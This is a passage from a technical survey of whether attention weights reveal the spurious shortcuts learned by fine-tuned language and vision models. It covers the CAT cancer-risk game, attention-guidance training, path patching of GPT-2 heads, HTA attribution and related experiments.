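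## An invented cancer-risk task where the causal words are known

*CAT* uses an artificial task, the Spurious Token Game, in which a formula determines the correct answer, so the causal words are known. Film reviews have no list of causal and spurious words, and doctors' biographies have only a partial one. The researchers fine-tuned three GPT-type models on the task and examined how one of them distributed its attention. They then tested a training method that steers attention toward the causal words.

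### The rules of the game

In the easy version, each input lists eight attributes of an invented person, with a number for each, and the model has to answer "high risk" or "low risk" of lung cancer. Smoking, weight and exercise are causal. The researchers gave them random values from 1 to 10 and calculated:

risk = 1.2 × smoking + 0.7 × weight − exercise

A result of 7.2 or more means high risk. Three other attributes are spurious. In the training data, "yellow fingers" is 1.5 times the value for smoking, clothing size equals weight, and "hormones" is half the value for exercise, all rounded down. The last two attributes, room size and "certain gene", have random values unrelated to the rest.

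The in-distribution test keeps these relationships. In the out-of-distribution test, the spurious attributes get their own random values from 1 to 10, so clothing size no longer matches weight.

Suppose someone scores 6 for smoking, 3 for exercise and 5 for weight. The risk is 7.2 + 3.5 − 3 = 7.7, which is high. The table shows the results of three rules a model could learn, first with a matching clothing size and then with a different one.

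| Rule for the weight term | Weight 5, clothing size 5 | Weight 5, clothing size 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × weight | 7.7 (high) | 7.7 (high) |
| 0.7 × clothing size | 7.7 (high) | 5.6 (low) |
| 0.35 × weight + 0.35 × clothing size | 7.7 (high) | 6.65 (low) |

Only the first rule is correct, but all three give the same answer for every training example. Accuracy on the in-distribution test doesn't distinguish them either.

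The published description doesn't make clear whether the researchers balanced the "high" and "low" answers. They presumably did, because *CAT* treats accuracy near 50% as no better than guessing. If instead every value from 1 to 10 were equally likely, only 337 of the 1,000 possible combinations of smoking, weight and exercise would give a high risk, so a model that always answered "low" would be right 66% of the time.

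### What attention showed in TinyLlama

The researchers fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B on 400, 800 and 1,600 examples. They averaged its attention over all layers and heads and plotted how much went to each kind of attribute.

With 400 examples, the three kinds received similar attention, and the model had learned little, with 62.25% accuracy on the in-distribution test and 53.50% on the out-of-distribution test. With 800 examples, accuracy rose to 89.50% and 60.75%, and the researchers concluded that the model was relying on the spurious attributes. With 1,600 examples, it reached 95.50% and 65.25%. The model had clearly learned the task as the training data presented it, but causal and spurious attributes received similar attention, so the attention weights still didn't show which attributes were causal.

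The researchers plotted these distributions for TinyLlama only, so the other two models may have behaved differently. An average over every head could also hide a single head that separated the two kinds of words.

### Why attention can't separate matched words

Training changes a model's attention only in ways that reduce its errors on the training examples. Weight and clothing size are always equal in those examples, so a model makes the same errors whichever one it uses, and the data don't favour attending to weight over clothing size.

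An even split is a natural result. In Khani and Liang's simple model, training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Coefficients of 0.35 on both attributes give 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245, while a coefficient of 0.7 on only one gives 0.49. A transformer is much more complicated, but there is no obvious reason for it to rely on one attribute instead. If TinyLlama did use both attributes, its similar attention to both accurately reflected the model but couldn't show which attribute was spurious.

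No number of training examples could teach a model to prefer weight to clothing size. It might still do so because it read about obesity and cancer during pretraining, and the order of the attributes or of the training examples could matter too. Enough data could teach a model to prefer exercise to "hormones", because exercise values of 4 and 5 both round to a "hormones" value of 2, which makes exercise a slightly better predictor of the answer. Separate attention results for each pair would have tested this, but *CAT* doesn't report them.

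Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalPrune*, make a related argument about models that answer questions about pictures. In their example, a model asked for the colour of a red car on a beach may attend to the sand because cars and beaches often appeared together in its training data. They define the importance of a piece of the picture as the change in the model's output when they mask it. They derive a formula in which the average attention on a piece equals its importance plus a bias from the other pieces that vary with it.

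We can't take the formula literally, because an attention weight is a share and the importance score is a distance between two outputs. They can differ even if no pieces vary together. The score also depends only on the model's output, so if the model relied on the sand, the sand would count as important.

### More data and larger models

The next table gives percentage accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, with the in-distribution result before the slash and the out-of-distribution result after it. "LoRA" is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The hard version of the game has 14 attributes and 3,000 training examples, and the answer is a number from 0 to 100.

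| Model | 400 examples | 800 examples | 1,600 examples | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, all parameters | 62.25 / 53.50 | 89.50 / 60.75 | 95.50 / 65.25 | 32.2 / 4.1 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, LoRA | 62.75 / 59.25 | 83.50 / 56.75 | 96.00 / 61.50 | 31.9 / 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all parameters | 55.00 / 53.50 | 94.50 / 79.00 | 95.50 / 79.75 | 56.6 / 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA | 81.50 / 78.50 | 93.25 / 82.00 | 95.75 / 82.00 | 51.5 / 38.7 |
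| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 90.50 / 86.25 | 93.25 / 64.50 | 96.00 / 88.25 | 57.8 / 49.6 |

With 1,600 examples, all the models did about equally well on the in-distribution test, but their out-of-distribution accuracy ranged from 61.50% to 88.25%. The largest model did best, perhaps because it had learned more about the causes of cancer before fine-tuning. Unfamiliar numbers may also explain part of the drop in accuracy, since "hormones" never exceeds 5 in training but goes up to 10 in the out-of-distribution test.

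Llama's results are the strangest. Its out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 86.25% to 64.50% when the researchers doubled the training data from 400 to 800 examples, then rose to 88.25% when they doubled the data again. The fall amounts to 87 more errors on the 400 test cases, far too many to be explained by which cases were chosen. But the researchers used one random seed throughout. If a model can fit the training data using either weight or clothing size, chance differences in training might determine which it uses, and another run on the same 800 examples could have scored much higher.

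### How Causal Attention Tuning works

Causal Attention Tuning gives the model information that the training examples lack. It starts with a list of which words in a text lead to which later words. For ordinary tasks, the researchers wrote a few lists by hand and had an assistant model, ChatGLM-4-air, write the rest. In one example, William has 2 bottle caps and buys 41 more, and the list links the answer, 43, to "2 bottle caps" and "41 more". *CAT* includes the instructions given to the assistant for four sets of school questions, but none for the cancer-risk game, whose causal words are already known from the formula.

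During fine-tuning, the method averages the model's attention over all layers and heads. At each position that should depend on causal words, it calculates *C*, the average weight on the causal tokens, and *N*, the average weight on the other tokens the model has read so far. It then adds a penalty to the training loss:

max(0, α − *C*/*N*)

If α is 0.3, *C* is 0.005 and *N* is 0.020, the ratio is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.05. The penalty is zero once *C* reaches 0.006. The penalty's weight also falls to about 37% of its previous value with each pass through the training data.

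For most experiments, α was between 0.05 and 0.35, so a causal token could satisfy the penalty with a third of the attention of an average token. The values are probably this low because of the attention sink at the start of the text, which raises *N*. Suppose an input has 60 tokens, ten of them causal, and the first token gets 70% of the attention. If the other 59 tokens share the rest equally, *C* is about 0.005 and *N*, which includes the first token, is about 0.019. The ratio is then 0.27, so an α of 0.3 requires causal tokens to get slightly more than an equal share of the remaining attention.

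The example also shows a weakness: the penalty can disappear while weight and clothing size still get the same attention. This happens if the first token's share drops to 60% and the other tokens still share the rest equally, which raises the ratio to 0.36. However, the researchers' plots for TinyLlama show attention to the causal words growing as α increases, so the method did more than weaken the sink.

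HuaSLIM also trained attention toward a target, but its target came from simulated reading times and had no direct connection to the correct answer.

### Gains and exceptions

The table shows how Causal Attention Tuning changed accuracy on the out-of-distribution tests, in percent.

| Model | 400 examples | 800 examples | 1,600 examples | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, all parameters | 53.50 → 63.75 | 60.75 → 66.25 | 65.25 → 77.00 | 4.1 → 6.1 |
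| TinyLlama-1.1B, LoRA | 59.25 → 65.50 | 56.75 → 63.50 | 61.50 → 69.50 | 5.9 → 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all parameters | 53.50 → 62.50 | 79.00 → 79.00 | 79.75 → 83.25 | 25.4 → 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA | 78.50 → 78.50 | 82.00 → 88.00 | 82.00 → 84.25 | 38.7 → 46.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 86.25 → 89.00 | 64.50 → 90.50 | 88.25 → 89.25 | 49.6 → 58.5 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 cases and stayed the same in two, both with Qwen. The average gain was 7.6 points, or 5.3 without the two largest gains. Gains were smaller on the in-distribution tests, where Qwen with LoRA fell from 93.25% to 90.50% with 800 examples.

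Llama's jump from 64.50% to 90.50% probably exaggerates the method's benefit, because much of the 26-point gain may be due to one bad run of ordinary fine-tuning. Where ordinary fine-tuning had gone well, the method added 2.75 points with 400 examples and 1 point with 1,600.

The choice of α is also a problem. For the easy version, the researchers tried values from 0.05 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05, which means up to seven guided runs for each ordinary one. They list no validation set for the game, and if they chose the best α by test accuracy, the guided models had several chances to get a lucky run. This doesn't apply to Qwen's gain from 25.4% to 55.9% on the hard version, where they fixed α at 0.2 for every fully fine-tuned model. That gain is the most convincing result in the table, although it also comes from a single seed.

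Steering also failed to remove much of TinyLlama's reliance on the shortcut. After training on 1,600 examples with the penalty, the model was right on 95.75% of the in-distribution test but only 77.00% of the out-of-distribution test.

On school mathematics and science questions with no planted shortcut, the average gain for each model and type of fine-tuning was between 1.1 and 2.5 points. A few results got worse. Qwen with LoRA, for example, fell from 70.5% to 68.6% on one set of arithmetic problems.

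### What the gains say about reading attention

These results suggest that steering attention during training can change which attributes a model uses. They don't show that an ordinary model's attention reliably identifies those attributes. Causal Attention Tuning starts with known causal words and trains the model to attend to them, whereas Wang and colleagues had to use attention to find the causal words. Before Causal Attention Tuning, TinyLlama's attention did not distinguish causal from spurious words.

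The researchers also never steered attention toward irrelevant attributes or random words for comparison, so some of the gain could come from the penalty disturbing training in a helpful way, regardless of which words it favours.

### Guiding BERT toward random words

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, made this comparison with BERT and its newer relative DeBERTa. They guided the last layer's attention from [CLS], averaged over the heads, the same quantity Wang and colleagues used to score words. They also tried attention rollout and the average of BERT's top three heads, but the results did not change significantly.

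Their texts came with highlights on the words that people had marked as the reason for a label. They guided attention toward the highlighted words in one set of models and toward the same number of randomly chosen words in another, avoiding highlighted ones where possible.

Three of their five penalties compared the model's attention with a target. For "I hate this movie", with "hate" highlighted, the target is 0.475 for "hate" and 0.175 for each of the other words. In a long text, the target gives highlighted words a much smaller share of the attention. An average film review in their data has 489 tokens, 33 of them highlighted, and the target gives those 33 only 16% of the attention in total.

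They tested the models on sentiment, hate speech and opinions about political topics. Guidance helped most with few training examples, but random words often worked about as well as highlighted ones. The table shows BERT's F1 scores, averaged over three runs, after training on 500 film reviews.

| Penalty | Words that guided attention | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.74 | 0.53 |
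| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Highlighted | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Random | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mean squared error | Highlighted | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Mean squared error | Random | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Mean absolute error | Highlighted | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Mean absolute error | Random | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of shares is from another. With this penalty, the choice of words hardly mattered, and with mean absolute error, random words did better. The unguided score of 0.74 had a standard deviation of 0.16 across the three runs, so part of the improvement may just come from avoiding bad runs. With all 1,472 training reviews, BERT scored 0.92 without guidance and between 0.88 and 0.95 with it.

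Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that guidance adds noise, which makes it harder to memorize training examples. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that memorizing was the only way to learn them. The unguided BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps, but the guided models did not. It made little difference whether their guidance came from highlighted or random words.

### A planted shortcut in the punctuation

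Highlighted words did have an advantage against a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues altered a quarter, half or three quarters of 500 film reviews, changing full stops and question marks to exclamation marks in the positive ones, and full stops and exclamation marks to question marks in the negative ones. They tested the models on reviews with ordinary punctuation and on reviews with the shortcut reversed. The table gives BERT's F1 scores with the mean squared error penalty.

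| Altered training reviews | Words that guided attention | Ordinary punctuation | Reversed shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| | Highlighted | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| | Random | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 50% | None | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| | Highlighted | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| | Random | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 75% | None | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| | Highlighted | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| | Random | 0.57 | 0.00 |

The last three rows show that guidance toward highlighted words raised the score on ordinary reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, so BERT had learned more about which words express praise and complaint. But when the punctuation contradicted the words, BERT still followed the punctuation almost every time. A developer who tested only on ordinary reviews would have thought that the guidance had removed most of BERT's reliance on punctuation.

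DeBERTa relied less on the punctuation. With three quarters of the reviews altered, it scored 0.05 without guidance when the shortcut was reversed. The mean absolute error penalty raised this score to 0.37 with highlighted words and 0.20 with random words. Increasing the penalty's weight generally improved scores on this test when the guidance came from highlighted words.

### When attention changes and other explanations don't

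Herrewijnen and colleagues also checked whether guidance changed the models' SHAP scores. They measured how often a highlighted word ranked above an unhighlighted one, where 0.5 is chance. For BERT trained on 500 sentences from SST, guidance with the Kullback–Leibler penalty raised this figure from 0.42 to 0.80 for attention but only from 0.60 to 0.62 for SHAP. Either the guidance barely changed which words the model used, or SHAP couldn't detect the change. The punctuation experiment somewhat supports the second explanation, since the models' behaviour changed there but their SHAP scores hardly did.

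Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, had found the same pattern with more attribution methods and 15 training runs. They fine-tuned a relative of RoBERTa on SST-2 and guided it toward highlighted words using either last-layer attention, attention rollout, or gradients multiplied by the input. For rollout and gradients, they had to force the model to match the highlights closely, because a milder penalty had little effect. The table compares the results for last-layer attention and rollout on the same scale. DecompX, an attribution method that follows each word's contribution through the whole network, serves as an independent check.

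| Guidance | Last-layer attention | Attention rollout | DecompX | F1 on SST-2 | F1 on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Last-layer attention, mild | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.943 | 0.951 |
| Last-layer attention, forced | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Attention rollout, forced | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.911 | 0.924 |

Guiding the last layer changed little besides that layer's attention. Information from different words has already mixed by then, so [CLS] can attend to "good" and still receive the same information the model used before. Guiding rollout affected every layer and changed DecompX's scores, but it made the model less accurate on both kinds of review. Forced guidance through gradients similarly reduced performance, with F1 scores of 0.916 on SST-2 and 0.890 on Yelp. The models that relied more on the words people had highlighted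 were therefore worse at classifying new reviews.

In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, a study of English and Portuguese text, Eilertsen (2026) trained a classifier to match its attention to human highlights. The study reported explanations that were closer to the highlights and more faithful to the model, without a loss of fairness. Training rewarded the closer match, so only the gain in faithfulness conflicts with the findings of Ferreira and colleagues. Guiding attention in this way may make it a better explanation in some models, but the classifiers of Wang and colleagues did not have this training.

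## Actor names in film reviews: which attention heads carry the shortcut

An average over many attention heads can hide one that attends to a shortcut, so Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (*Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, 2025) looked for individual heads. They planted a shortcut in film reviews, traced its effect through the model, and used the heads they found to score the words in a review.

### A shortcut in 72 reviews

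Eshuijs and colleagues built a dataset, ActorCorr, from IMDB reviews. They put the name of a "good" actor into a few positive training reviews and the name of a "bad" actor into a few negative ones, then fine-tuned GPT-2 to label the reviews. To test whether the model had learned the shortcut, they put the good actor into negative test reviews and the bad actor into positive ones. This doesn't change the reviewer's opinion, so a model that ignored the names would be just as accurate as before.

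They altered only 72 training reviews, or 0.3% of the total, but the wrong actor reduced accuracy by 33 points on average. (One passage in the paper gives the share as 0.03%, which must be a misprint, since that would be about seven reviews.)

Wang and colleagues' penalty for rare words can rank an actor's name below harmless common words even when the name strongly distorts the model's predictions. If the name occurs 36 times and λ = 8, it would need an average attention score almost three times as high as that of a word with 1,000 occurrences to rank equally.

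ActorCorr resembles the earlier tests with planted tokens but uses ordinary names, which GPT-2 may have seen before fine-tuning. This makes the shortcut more realistic, though it is still cleaner than most natural shortcuts.

### How path patching works

To find the heads that affected the label, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, a technique from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence. To measure a head's direct effect on the label, a researcher takes four steps:

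1. Run the model on a review that contains the shortcut name, and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the same review with a neutral name, and save those outputs too.
3. Run it on the first review again, but give the chosen head its output from step 2 and hold all the other heads at their outputs from step 1.
4. Record how much the difference between the two label scores has changed.

Suppose the difference between the "positive" and "negative" scores is 3.0 points with the good actor's name and 1.0 point with a neutral name. The good actor's name then adds 2.0 points. If replacing one head's output lowers the difference from 3.0 to 1.8, that head directly carries 1.2 points, or 60% of the name's effect.

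Unlike ordinary activation patching, path patching holds the other heads fixed. In ordinary patching, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains, a change to one component affects everything in the later layers. Suppose an early head influences the label only by changing what a later head copies. Ordinary patching of the early head would change the label scores but wouldn't show that the effect passes through the later head. Path patching would find no direct effect on the scores, because the later head keeps its saved output. The researcher could then let the change reach only the later head and check whether the resulting change in that head's output changes the scores.

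### Head 11.2 and the early decision

A few heads in the late layers carried much of the direct effect. The most important was head 11.2, the third head in the last of GPT-2's 12 layers (numbering starts at 0). These heads used information from the early layers to attend more to the shortcut names and push the prediction toward the label that went with the name.

Eshuijs and colleagues describe this shortcut as a premature decision. GPT-2 can't attend to later text, so the vector at a name in the first sentence can't contain anything from the rest of the review. If the vector already favours "positive", that must be because of the name and the few words before it. The late heads then copy this information to the end of the text, where GPT-2 makes its prediction.

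When the researchers tested the selected components together as a circuit, it reproduced 57% of the name's effect in one class and 69% in the other. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) describes such a test as examining the claim that the chosen paths carry the effect and all other paths are unimportant. The circuit is incomplete by that standard because it leaves 43% and 31% of the effect unexplained.

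The important heads also changed with the pair of actors and the share of altered reviews. A developer who finds that head 11.2 carries the shortcut for one pair of names can't assume it does so for another actor.

### Head-based Token Attribution

Eshuijs and colleagues used the late heads to build a new attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). For each selected head, it multiplies the attention on a token by how far the content copied from that token would push the prediction toward one label. It then adds up the results over the selected heads. We can write the score of token *i* as:

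HTA(*i*) = Σ α × (*f*(*x*) · *d*)

The sum runs over the selected heads. For each head, α is the head's attention weight on the token, *f*(*x*) is the token's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix, and *d* is the direction that raises the score for "positive" relative to "negative". The dot product *f*(*x*) · *d* is the token's label lean.

Kobayashi and colleagues used the length of *f*(*x*), but HTA also uses its direction. Suppose *d* is (1.5, 1). The vector (2, 1) has a lean of 3 + 1 = 4, a strong push toward "positive". The vector (1, −2) has the same length, but its lean is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, a weak push toward "negative".

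The next table shows HTA applied to the review "A dull Carver film", using two selected heads. Carver is an invented "good" actor, and all the numbers are also invented.

| Token | Attention, head 1 | Lean, head 1 | Attention, head 2 | Lean, head 2 | Average attention | HTA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| dull | 0.10 | −1.0 | 0.20 | −2.0 | 0.15 | −0.50 |
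| Carver | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| film | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Average attention ranks "A" far above every other word and ties "dull" with "Carver". HTA ranks "Carver" first, gives "dull" a negative score, and gives "A" a score near zero. The large weight on "A" is typical of an attention sink. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) documents such sinks in many left-to-right language models, though never in the first two layers.

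HTA doesn't solve the problem of mixed information, so the score at a position may not reflect the word there. For example, a comma after an actor's name can carry information about the actor, so the highest score might fall on the comma. The method also counts only what the selected heads add directly to the label scores, so it would miss an effect that passes through a later feed-forward layer.

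### Comparing HTA with integrated gradients and LIME

Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with integrated gradients and LIME, using two measures of how well the scores separate shortcuts from other cases. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-shortcut, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by their standard deviation.

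AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the words, while *d* measures the gap between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Suppose a method scores three shortcuts 5, 6 and 7 and three other words 1, 2 and 3. Every shortcut ranks above every other word, so AUROC is 1. The averages differ by 4 and the standard deviation within each group is 1, so *d* is 4. If the other words scored 2, 3 and 4 instead, AUROC would still be 1, but *d* would fall to 3. A wider gap helps a developer who has to choose a cutoff without knowing which words are shortcuts.

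*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* concludes that HTA is effective at detecting shortcuts. HTA also takes little compute, since it needs one forward pass per review. The paper's main text gives 3,000 passes for LIME, although an appendix gives 1,000.

The comparison leaves out the work of choosing the heads. Path patching needs a separate run for each head it tests, using pairs of reviews, one with a suspected name and one with a neutral name. The extra runs matter little, because the researcher does them only once for each model. The bigger problem is that path patching starts from a known shortcut, while LIME and integrated gradients were run without that information. HTA may therefore work best for finding more examples of a suspected shortcut, such as other actors' names, and even then the relevant heads might differ.

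It is also unclear how well HTA would detect other kinds of shortcut, because Eshuijs and colleagues tested only actor names in a small model. A name is easy to locate because it occupies one or two positions, whereas the word overlap that HANS tests for is not tied to a particular position.

### Switching off the heads

Switching off the selected heads made the model less sensitive to the actors' names, as expected if those heads carry the shortcut. In this test, the wrong actor's name reduced accuracy by 30 points in the original model and by 6 points after the researchers switched off the heads. This is better evidence than the attention weights alone because it shows that the model's behaviour depended on those heads.

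The drop from 30 to 6 is an 80% reduction in the effect, which is more than the circuit's 57% and 69%. These figures can all be right, because accuracy depends only on which label has the higher score. Suppose a negative review has a score difference of −1, and the good actor's name adds 2. The difference becomes +1, and the model gets the review wrong. Removing 60% of the name's effect brings the difference down to −0.2, which restores the correct label even though the name still has some influence.

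Attention heads can also carry shortcuts that no one planted. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes a shortcut from pretraining that leads models to complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The preference for "bird" was weaker when the prompt said "cannot" instead of "can", so some part of the network had processed the negation, but other attention modules still promoted the wrong answer. Switching off some of these modules largely restored the expected preference.

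Switching off an attention head removes all the information it copies from every word. To test whether the head's attention to one word matters, a researcher must block only that attention.

### Blocking attention to a name

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, did this with Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between answers to a question about a text. Each answer has a short name and a one-sentence description. For example, the model might send a customer's message to "billing", "technical" or "other", with a description of what each department handles. The model computes each answer's score from a marker token in front of that answer, which plays much the same role as [CLS] in BERT.

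The researchers moved each name to a different description, so that "billing" might appear next to the description of the technical department. The descriptions define the answers, so the model should follow them. In a sample of 320 questions, a fine-tuned version of Laya instead followed the name 66.9% of the time.

They then blocked attention from each marker to its own answer's name, but only in layers 14 to 17 of the model's 28 layers (again counting from 0). The model then followed the name only 16.2% of the time. With the names back in their original places, its accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 90.3% before the block. Blocking the markers' attention to the question or the text in those layers had almost no effect, and blocking attention to the descriptions made the shortcut stronger. These results are direct evidence that attention to the names contributed to the shortcut.

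Unlike Eshuijs and colleagues, they found no head with a dominant role. Replacing one head's output with its average value reduced the shortcut by at most 8.8 points. The researchers ranked the heads on two types of question and tested the ranking on two others, with these results:

| Heads replaced | Followed the name | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Top 10 | 66.9% | 87.5% |
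| Top 40 | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Top 80 | 29.4% | 41.9% |

Removing enough heads to substantially weaken the shortcut also made the model much worse at its task. Blocking one kind of attention in a few layers was far more precise.

In this model, attention weights roughly indicated the layers where the shortcut operated, but were a poor guide to which heads mattered. One head gave 74.8% of its attention to the names, but across all 448 heads, attention to the names had a rank correlation of 0.01 with the effect of replacing the head. For groups of four layers, the correlation was 0.73, though this comes from only 13 overlapping groups.

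These results don't contradict the findings on GPT-2, since the models and shortcuts are different, but they show that a developer can't count on finding another head like 11.2. If many heads copy the same name, removing any one of them may change little, even when the model depends on their combined output.

### An annotation in the corner of an X-ray

The same difficulty arose when Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied medical images in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*. Their transformer divides a picture into 196 square patches and treats each one like a token. Hospitals often stamp text on X-rays, and a model could use the stamp as a shortcut if some hospitals have more patients with a certain disease. On a chest X-ray with "D CLINO" written in the top left corner, one head put 0.346 of its attention on a single patch of the text. Attention spread equally would have put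 0.0051 on each patch, and the highest weight from any other head was 0.124.

The figure of 0.346 comes from one image. In 123 of 200 X-rays (62%), the head attended more than twice as strongly to the top left corner as to the centre. The average weight on a corner patch in those 123 images was 0.0164, so the nine patches together received about 15% of the head's attention.

To test whether the annotation attracted the attention, Muhumuza and Kalenzi first used software to fill the corner with realistic tissue texture. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in the 123 affected images and hardly changed in the others. This confirms that the annotation influenced where the head attended, but does not show whether it influenced the diagnosis.

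Their second test, which concerned the diagnosis, did not confirm that the attention mattered. They switched off the head in a version of the model that another developer had fine-tuned on X-rays and counted how many predictions changed.

| Heads switched off | Affected images | Other images | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one head | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| That head and two others | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

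Switching these heads off changed slightly fewer predictions for the affected images, when it should have changed more if the heads had carried a shortcut from the annotation to the diagnosis. A second classifier with only the one head switched off showed no significant difference either.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that other parts of the model carry the same information, so removing three heads has no visible effect. The results for Laya show that this is possible. But removing the heads would also have no visible effect if the classifier didn't use the annotation at all. There is some reason to suspect this, because they first found the head in a model trained on general images, before any training on X-rays. That model could not have learned that an annotation predicts a disease. The head may just respond to sharp contrast, since it also attended to a plain grey patch placed over the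 annotation.

After full fine-tuning on 200 X-rays, 121 of the 123 affected images still showed the pattern. The annotation may have helped with the task, as Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest, or the small amount of training may have left the head mostly unchanged. A more direct test would be to remove the annotation and see whether the diagnosis changes, but they reported only how its removal changed the attention.

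### Irrelevant clauses in maths problems

Irrelevant text can also mislead reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added an irrelevant clause to maths problems. For instance, a problem about the price of three notebooks might also mention that one has a blue cover. These clauses reduced average accuracy from 65.2% to 53.7% across five models and five sets of problems.

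To study the cause, Fu and colleagues compared each model's internal vectors with and without the clause and calculated the main direction of the difference. They then found where in the model's written reasoning this direction was strongest. Because attention to the problem declines as the text gets longer, they used other positions about equally far into the same text as controls.

The selected positions gave the irrelevant clause 1.6 to 3.5 times as much attention as the controls did, depending on the model. For the rest of the problem, the ratio was between 0.92 and 1.06, so the extra attention was specific to the clause. This is less surprising because the researchers had selected positions where the clause strongly affected the model's vectors. The ratio doesn't show how much attention the clause received overall, or whether that attention caused the mistakes.

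Fu and colleagues edited the models' weights so that certain attention heads and feed-forward neurons could no longer add to the directions associated with the errors. Accuracy rose to 65.5% on the altered problems and 67.2% on the original ones. The errors therefore depended partly on what these components added. This doesn't show that the errors depended on the extra attention to the clause, because the researchers never blocked that attention.

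The results for heads and neurons make the role of attention less clear. Editing only the neurons reduced the share of responses that repeated wording from the irrelevant clause by 77.5%. Editing only the heads, with a different direction, reduced it by 0.6%. Attention must still have moved information about the clause to the later positions, since neurons can't move information between positions. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra attention that Fu and colleagues measured did this.

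Blocking that attention would test this, but the result is hard to predict. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) suppressed Llama-3.1-8B's attention to misspelled words in the problems it was given. Accuracy fell, by up to 31 points on a set of school maths problems. The attention was helping the model, since a misspelled word usually still conveys most of its meaning. An irrelevant clause contains nothing the model needs, so blocking attention to it might improve accuracy instead.

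## Do attention attributions hold from one model to another?

Eshuijs and colleagues found a dominant shortcut head in GPT-2, while Khan and colleagues found none in Laya. Lists of shortcuts can also differ between models. Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT and RoBERTa on the same film reviews, and "Spielberg" comes near the top of the attention list for BERT only. RoBERTa may not rely on the name, or it may rely on it just as much in a way that its attention weights don't show. The difference could also be due to chance, in which case retraining BERT with another random seed might produce a different list. Researchers have studied all three possibilities, but seldom with attention weights and fine-tuned text classifiers together.

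### Whether two models use the same evidence

Equally accurate models can rely on different attributes. In the cancer-risk task, TinyLlama, Qwen and Llama were about equally accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy differed widely once the spurious attributes stopped matching the causal ones. The models differ in size, design and pretraining, so it is hard to say what caused the gap.

*Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a vision transformer similar to the one in the X-ray study. The versions had the same architecture and differed only in their training. One learned from labelled images. The other two, DINO and MAE, first learned from images without labels, MAE by reconstructing hidden patches.

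For each picture, the researchers removed one patch at a time and recorded how much the model's confidence in the correct label changed. They then used two scores to compare patches inside a box around the object with patches outside it. One divides the average change outside the box by the average change inside, and the other does the same with the largest changes. A score above 1 suggests a spurious correlation.

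Suppose the three patches inside the box change the confidence by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and the four outside change it by 0.40, 0, 0 and 0. The score is 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, if we compare the averages, and 0.40/0.30, or 1.33, if we compare the largest changes. Only the second score reveals that the model relies heavily on one background patch, such as a watermark. Kang and colleagues found watermarks in some pictures with high scores.

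They analysed 26,317 pictures that all three models classified correctly, separately from 12,458 that at least one model got wrong. The training method significantly affected how much the models relied on spurious features, even though the architecture was the same. A list of shortcuts for one model may therefore be wrong for another, as *UNMASK* also suggested for BERT and RoBERTa.

The scores are only a rough measure of spuriousness, since the area around an object can be useful context. Removing one patch at a time can also miss a watermark that covers several patches, because the model may still recognize it from the rest. Kang and colleagues measured reliance by removal, so their results don't show whether attention would have revealed the same differences.

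### Averaged attention in Llama and Phi

Testing whether attention works equally well in two models requires comparing it with the parts of the input each model actually uses. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. These generative models answer a question about a text in the prompt or summarize it. They are not classifiers fine-tuned on labelled examples, so the results apply only indirectly to the methods for finding shortcuts in reviews.

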